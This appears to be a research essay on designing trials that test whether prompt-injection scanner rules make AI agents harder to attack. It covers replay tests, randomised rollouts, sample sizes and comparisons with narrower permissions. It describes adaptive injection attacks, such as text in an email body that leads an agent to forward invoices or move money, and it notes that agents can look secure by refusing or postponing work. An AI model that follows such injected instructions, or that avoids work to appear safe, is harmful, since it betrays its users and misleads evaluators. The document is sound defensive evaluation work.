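Rerunning attacks on a few closed alerts shows whether those repairs work, but not whether attackers succeed less often against agents built with prompt-injection rules than against agents built without them. No published study seems to have tested that. Shi and colleagues come fairly close by checking whether repaired MCP servers were still exploitable, but those repairs followed vulnerability reports, not alerts from a prompt-injection rule. Most experiments that attack agents test defences that work while the agent is running, such as filters.

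*Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 14 student teams built Android games. Eight teams could earn bonus points for better security-scanner results, and six for better general code quality. The teams rewarded for security had a median of about 5 alerts per 100 lines of code, compared with 8 for the others. Because the alerts came from the same scanners that decided the bonus, this result shows that the reward lowered the number of alerts per line, but doesn't establish whether the games became harder to attack.

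### Five outcomes, ranked by closeness to harm

A trial of prompt-injection rules could measure any of these outcomes, listed from the furthest from harm to the closest:

| Outcome | How a team could game it | How a reader could misread it |
|---|---|---|
| **Alerts raised** | Turn rules off | More alerts may come from a better scanner, not worse code |
| **Alerts closed** | Suppress them, or move the text to where the rule doesn't apply | The danger may still be there |
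| **Repairs that survive an attack test** | Block only the wording used in the test | The test leaves out dangers that never raised an alert |
| **Attack success against the whole agent** | Make the agent refuse or postpone most work | The rate depends on the attacker's skill and number of tries |
| **Real incidents** | Keep few logs, or define "incident" narrowly | An undetected theft looks the same as no theft |

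A clean scan after a repair is weak evidence that the repair is safe. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that rule-based static analysis was ineffective at detecting vulnerabilities planted in AI-written repairs.

Attacking the repaired code is a more informative test. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of repair agent and model on 41 flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a model. On average, 25.8% of repair attempts blocked every test attack and kept the program working. Depending on the repair agent, 27% to 44% of the failed attempts kept the program working but left an attack open, and another 11% to 25% stopped the attacks but broke something useful.

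One of these flaws, in LlamaIndex, let a model write a database command that created files on the server. A repair agent blocked commands containing words such as "attach", which also rejected harmless queries. The project's developers had instead made the database itself block the dangerous action.

Ma, Rong and colleagues fed the programs fixed malicious outputs instead of running a live model. This suits the LlamaIndex repair, which has to work whatever the model writes. It wouldn't suit the user-role repair for a system prompt, because that test has to show whether the model obeys. They also kept only the attacks that the developers' official repair blocked, which is reasonable for grading other repairs but guarantees that the official one passes. A team testing its own repairs should also keep the attacks that those repairs fail to block.

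### Attack success against a whole agent

The AgentDojo benchmark is a useful model for measuring attack success. According to *SecOPD* (2026), it has 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, 560 of them in an office setting with email, a calendar and stored files. The attacker's text is placed where outside text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. After the run, a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal, such as sending an email or moving money. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that this avoids relying on a language model as judge.

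AgentDojo scores the user's task and the attacker's goal separately, because an agent can complete both in one run. The email assistant could summarize the inbox accurately and also forward the invoices.

An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it does very little. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded under the default instructions, but the agent had often put off vaguely worded financial tasks, so the researchers told it to act without asking for clarification. Any trial should report how well the agent does its normal work alongside the attack success rate.

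Crashed runs can lower the measured success rate too. Suppose 30 of 100 runs time out and the attack succeeds in 14 of the other 70. The attack succeeds in 20% of completed runs, but the rate would appear to be 14% if the timeouts counted as successful defences. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) separates completed runs from failed and empty ones for this reason.

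Researchers also have to specify whether they are counting successful attempts or cases with at least one success. When Shi and colleagues attacked undefended agents, they succeeded in 57% of attempts and 64% of cases. The share of cases is closer to the real risk if attackers can keep trying.

### Why the attacks have to adapt

Fixed lists of attacks make many defences look far better than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One of the defences, Spotlighting, relies on labels, as the user-role repair does. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive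 Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap on a small model, where attack success rates that were low for fixed attacks reached up to 50% for adapted ones.

Testing only with fixed attacks can overstate a defence or hide a real improvement. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended AgentDojo with a language model that writes new attacks based on which earlier ones succeeded. PIGuard, a filter, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks got through. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, the fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time. A trial starting from that rate could show almost no improvement, even from a perfect repair.

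The strength of the attacker matters as much as whether it adapts. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had teams of AI agents share notes while searching for attacks that worked. The same target, Gemini 4 Argon, got very different results in 100 scenarios:

| Attacker | Tries per scenario | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded |
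|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 150 | 0% |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 150 | 13% |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | Up to 320 | 34% |

The attacker's goals were random and mostly harmless, such as logging a blood-pressure reading, and Kurakin and colleagues had switched off Google's defences outside the model. The 34% therefore does not estimate how often criminals would succeed. But it shows that a trial must use the same attacker and the same number of tries for every agent. Otherwise, a difference between groups could come entirely from the attacker.

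### Replay: attacking an agent before and after its repairs

The simplest trial looks at agents whose teams have already repaired an alert.

1. **Save two versions of each agent**, one from just before the repair and one from just after. Keep the model, the tools and the test inbox the same.
2. **Define success in advance**, for example as an invoice arriving at an outside address.
3. **Attack the old version** with a model that learns from each failed try, up to a fixed number of tries.
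4. **Attack the repaired version** with the same attacker and the same limit, and let it adapt to the repair.
5. **Run the agent's normal tasks** on both versions.
6. **Count the agents** that the attacker broke in only one version.

In step 4, the attacker should be allowed to use any route open to an outsider. If the repair removes the sender's display name from the system prompt, the attacker may put a malicious instruction in the body of the email instead. A test that tries only the display name would miss that attack.

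The attacker should begin testing each version with no memory of attacking the other. In one of the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the target resisted attacks in 35% of scenarios when the attackers kept no record of earlier successes, but in only 5% when they kept one. An attacker that had practised on the old version would make the repair look less effective than it is.

The attacker may also fail on both versions, which proves little. *RAISED* (2026) describes an adaptive attack on its own defence that never got a signal that could help it improve, and does not count the result as evidence that the defence was robust. To check that the attacker is strong enough, the team can start the replay by attacking a deliberately weakened copy of the agent. If the attacker can't break even that copy, the team needs a better one.

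A third version of each agent, with a sham repair (a similar edit elsewhere in the prompt), would show whether the alert pointed to the right place. Shi and colleagues added security warnings to tool descriptions and found that even a warning about the wrong kind of flaw cut successful attempts from 57% to 10%. Almost any cautious wording may therefore help against some attacks. If the sham repair works as well as the real one, the benefit came from editing the prompt at all, not from editing the line the rule flagged.

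Replay needs relatively few agents because it compares each agent with its own repaired version. As a made-up example, suppose the attacker breaks 40% of the old versions and 30% of the repaired ones, with 12% of agents breakable only before the repair and 2% only after it. A replay would then need about 108 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

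However, replay leaves out teams that ignored their alerts and agents that never triggered any. It also can't show whether a passed scan led a team to skip other tests or give the agent more tools.

### A randomised rollout

To include those effects, a trial has to compare all the teams that get the rules with similar teams that don't.

1. **Recruit teams** that already run agents, and record which tools each agent has.
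2. **Assign whole teams at random**, since colleagues share code and habits. Half get the rules now and half get them in six months.
3. **Leave the teams alone.** They can repair, suppress or ignore alerts as they normally would.
4. **Attack every agent after six months**, including those without alerts. The testers shouldn't know which teams had the rules.
5. **Compare the groups as assigned**, even if some teams with the rules never read an alert.
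6. **Record what else changed**, such as new tools, cancelled attack tests and normal tasks that stopped working.

GitHub is in a good position to run this trial because it already deploys new rules automatically. It could withhold a new rule from a random half of the companies that volunteer. It would also need the companies' permission to attack copies of their agents.

Nobody seems to have published a randomised rollout of a code scanner. In the student experiment by Rass and colleagues, both groups received scanner reports and only the reward differed. The researchers also assigned conditions to four class sections rather than to individual teams, so differences between sections or instructors could explain part of the result.

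Research on phishing, in which an attacker's email tricks a person into clicking a harmful link, offers a better model. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month experiment with about 19,800 employees of a healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, then sent everyone simulated phishing emails. Employees who clicked a link saw a lesson if they were in a training group and an error page if they were in the control group.

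The training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group on average. Click rates varied far more by email, from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. Without a control group, switching to an email that fewer people click on could have looked like a large benefit from training. A trial of code rules faces the same problem, because attackers and the agents' models may both change within six months.

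Ho and colleagues also found that people who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but they acknowledge that more careful people may have been more likely to finish the lessons. Comparing teams that fixed the flagged code with teams that ignored their alerts would have the same weakness, so step 5 compares the groups as assigned.

### How many agents a rollout needs

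For two equal groups, the approximate number of agents per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the rules. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a trial of useless rules would report a difference about one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times in five. If the rules cut the share of agents that an attacker can break from 40% to 30%:

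n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353

This assumes that every agent is independent. If each team owns five agents and the correlation within teams is 0.2, the trial needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many, or about 635 per group. That is 127 teams in each group. All the rates here are invented:

| Scenario | Agents per group |
|---|---|
| **Attack success falls from 40% to 30%, independent agents** | 353 |
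| **The same fall, five agents per team** | 635 |
| **Attack success falls from 40% to 38%, independent agents** | 9,300 |
| **Yearly incidents fall from 2% to 1%, independent agents** | 2,300 |

The 38% scenario may be more realistic than it looks. If the rules raise alerts on only one agent in five, and attack success falls by ten percentage points among those agents, the average fall across all agents is two points. Phishing training had a similar limit, because employees qualified for a lesson only if they clicked, and a median of 10% did so in each simulation.

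A company could save effort by running the attack tests only on agents with alerts, if it chose them the same way in both groups. To do that, it could scan the waiting group's code at the start without showing anyone the alerts. The trial would then compare only agents that had an alert on the first day, and would need hundreds per group instead of thousands. But it would miss mistakes that developers make later, and any false reassurance among teams whose first scan was clean.

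Real incidents are the outcome people care about most, but even halving them would be hard to detect. With 2,300 agents per group, the expected counts over a full year would be 46 incidents in one group and 23 in the other. Both groups would also need equally good monitoring, since better monitoring finds more incidents.

### Spending the same hours on permissions or manual review

Even if the rules work, another use of the same time might prevent more attacks. For a fair comparison, each option needs the same amount of time, for example 20 hours per agent.

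1. **Make three copies of each agent** and assign each copy at random to a developer with similar experience.
2. **Give each developer one method.** One uses the scanner's rules, one narrows the agent's permissions, and one reviews the code by hand.
3. **Count all the time spent**, including reading false alerts, writing repairs and restoring features that a change broke.
4. **Attack the original and all three copies** with the same adaptive attacker.
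5. **Compare attacks prevented and normal tasks lost**, after two hours of work and again after 20.

The two-hour check matters because rules may do best when time is short. A scan takes minutes and might find an obvious mistake, while narrowing permissions requires somebody to work out what the agent's users need. After 20 hours, the scanner may have nothing left to report, and the other two methods could be preventing more attacks.

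If the trial used separate agents for each method instead of copies, it would need more agents. With three comparisons between methods, dividing the 5% significance level by three reduces the chance of a false positive. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% would then require about 471 agents per group instead of 353. Ho and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment for their phishing groups.

Narrower permissions are likely to be a strong alternative to the rules. In AutoDojo, adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% with Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls to what the user's request seems to require. Progent lowered success on normal tasks by at most seven percentage points. It sets permissions automatically for each request, so a developer who removes tools by hand might get a different result.

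Checks in ordinary code may also work well against attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in the application's code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But a filter can recognise a known secret more easily than an unwanted email, so the same approach might work less well for the email assistant.

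The test tasks should match what the agent's users ask for, because the choice of tasks could determine which method performs best. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when users left the choice of action to outside content, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. For more specific requests, Ma, Li and colleagues found rates between 43% and 64%. A trial using only inbox summaries could make narrow permissions look as if they barely limit the agent, since a summary never needs the sending tool.

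### What the results would mean

The randomised rollout would strongly support the rules if they reduced the success rate of attacks adapted to them and the agents still did their normal work. If narrowing permissions prevented more attacks for the same hours of work, a team with limited time should start with permissions, though the rules would still make agents safer.

If only fixed attacks became less successful, the rules would mainly help against attackers who copy known tricks. That could still be worthwhile for an agent that nobody has much reason to target, but it would be poor protection for one that handles a company's invoices, because an attacker has more reason to keep trying.

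If alerts fell but attack success did not, that would suggest the rules only make agents look compliant. The trial has to be large enough to distinguish a lack of benefit from an inconclusive result. Suppose attackers break 40% of 353 independent agents without the rules and 38% of 353 with them. The 95% confidence interval runs from an increase in attack success of five percentage points to a decrease of nine, so the result is consistent with either a benefit or none. Researchers should decide on the smallest worthwhile benefit before the trial. They could conclude that the rules failed only if the interval excluded a benefit that large.

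Replay could then help explain the failure. If attacks still succeed against the repaired versions, either the repairs don't work or the attackers have found another route. If the attacks fail, perhaps too few agents had alerts, or teams suppressed most of their alerts instead of fixing the code.

Attacks might even succeed more often against the teams with the rules. The first thing to check would then be the records from step 6 of the rollout. If those teams cancelled more attack tests or gave their agents more tools than the other teams did, passing the scan probably made them overconfident. Researchers who counted only alerts would miss this and conclude that the rules worked.
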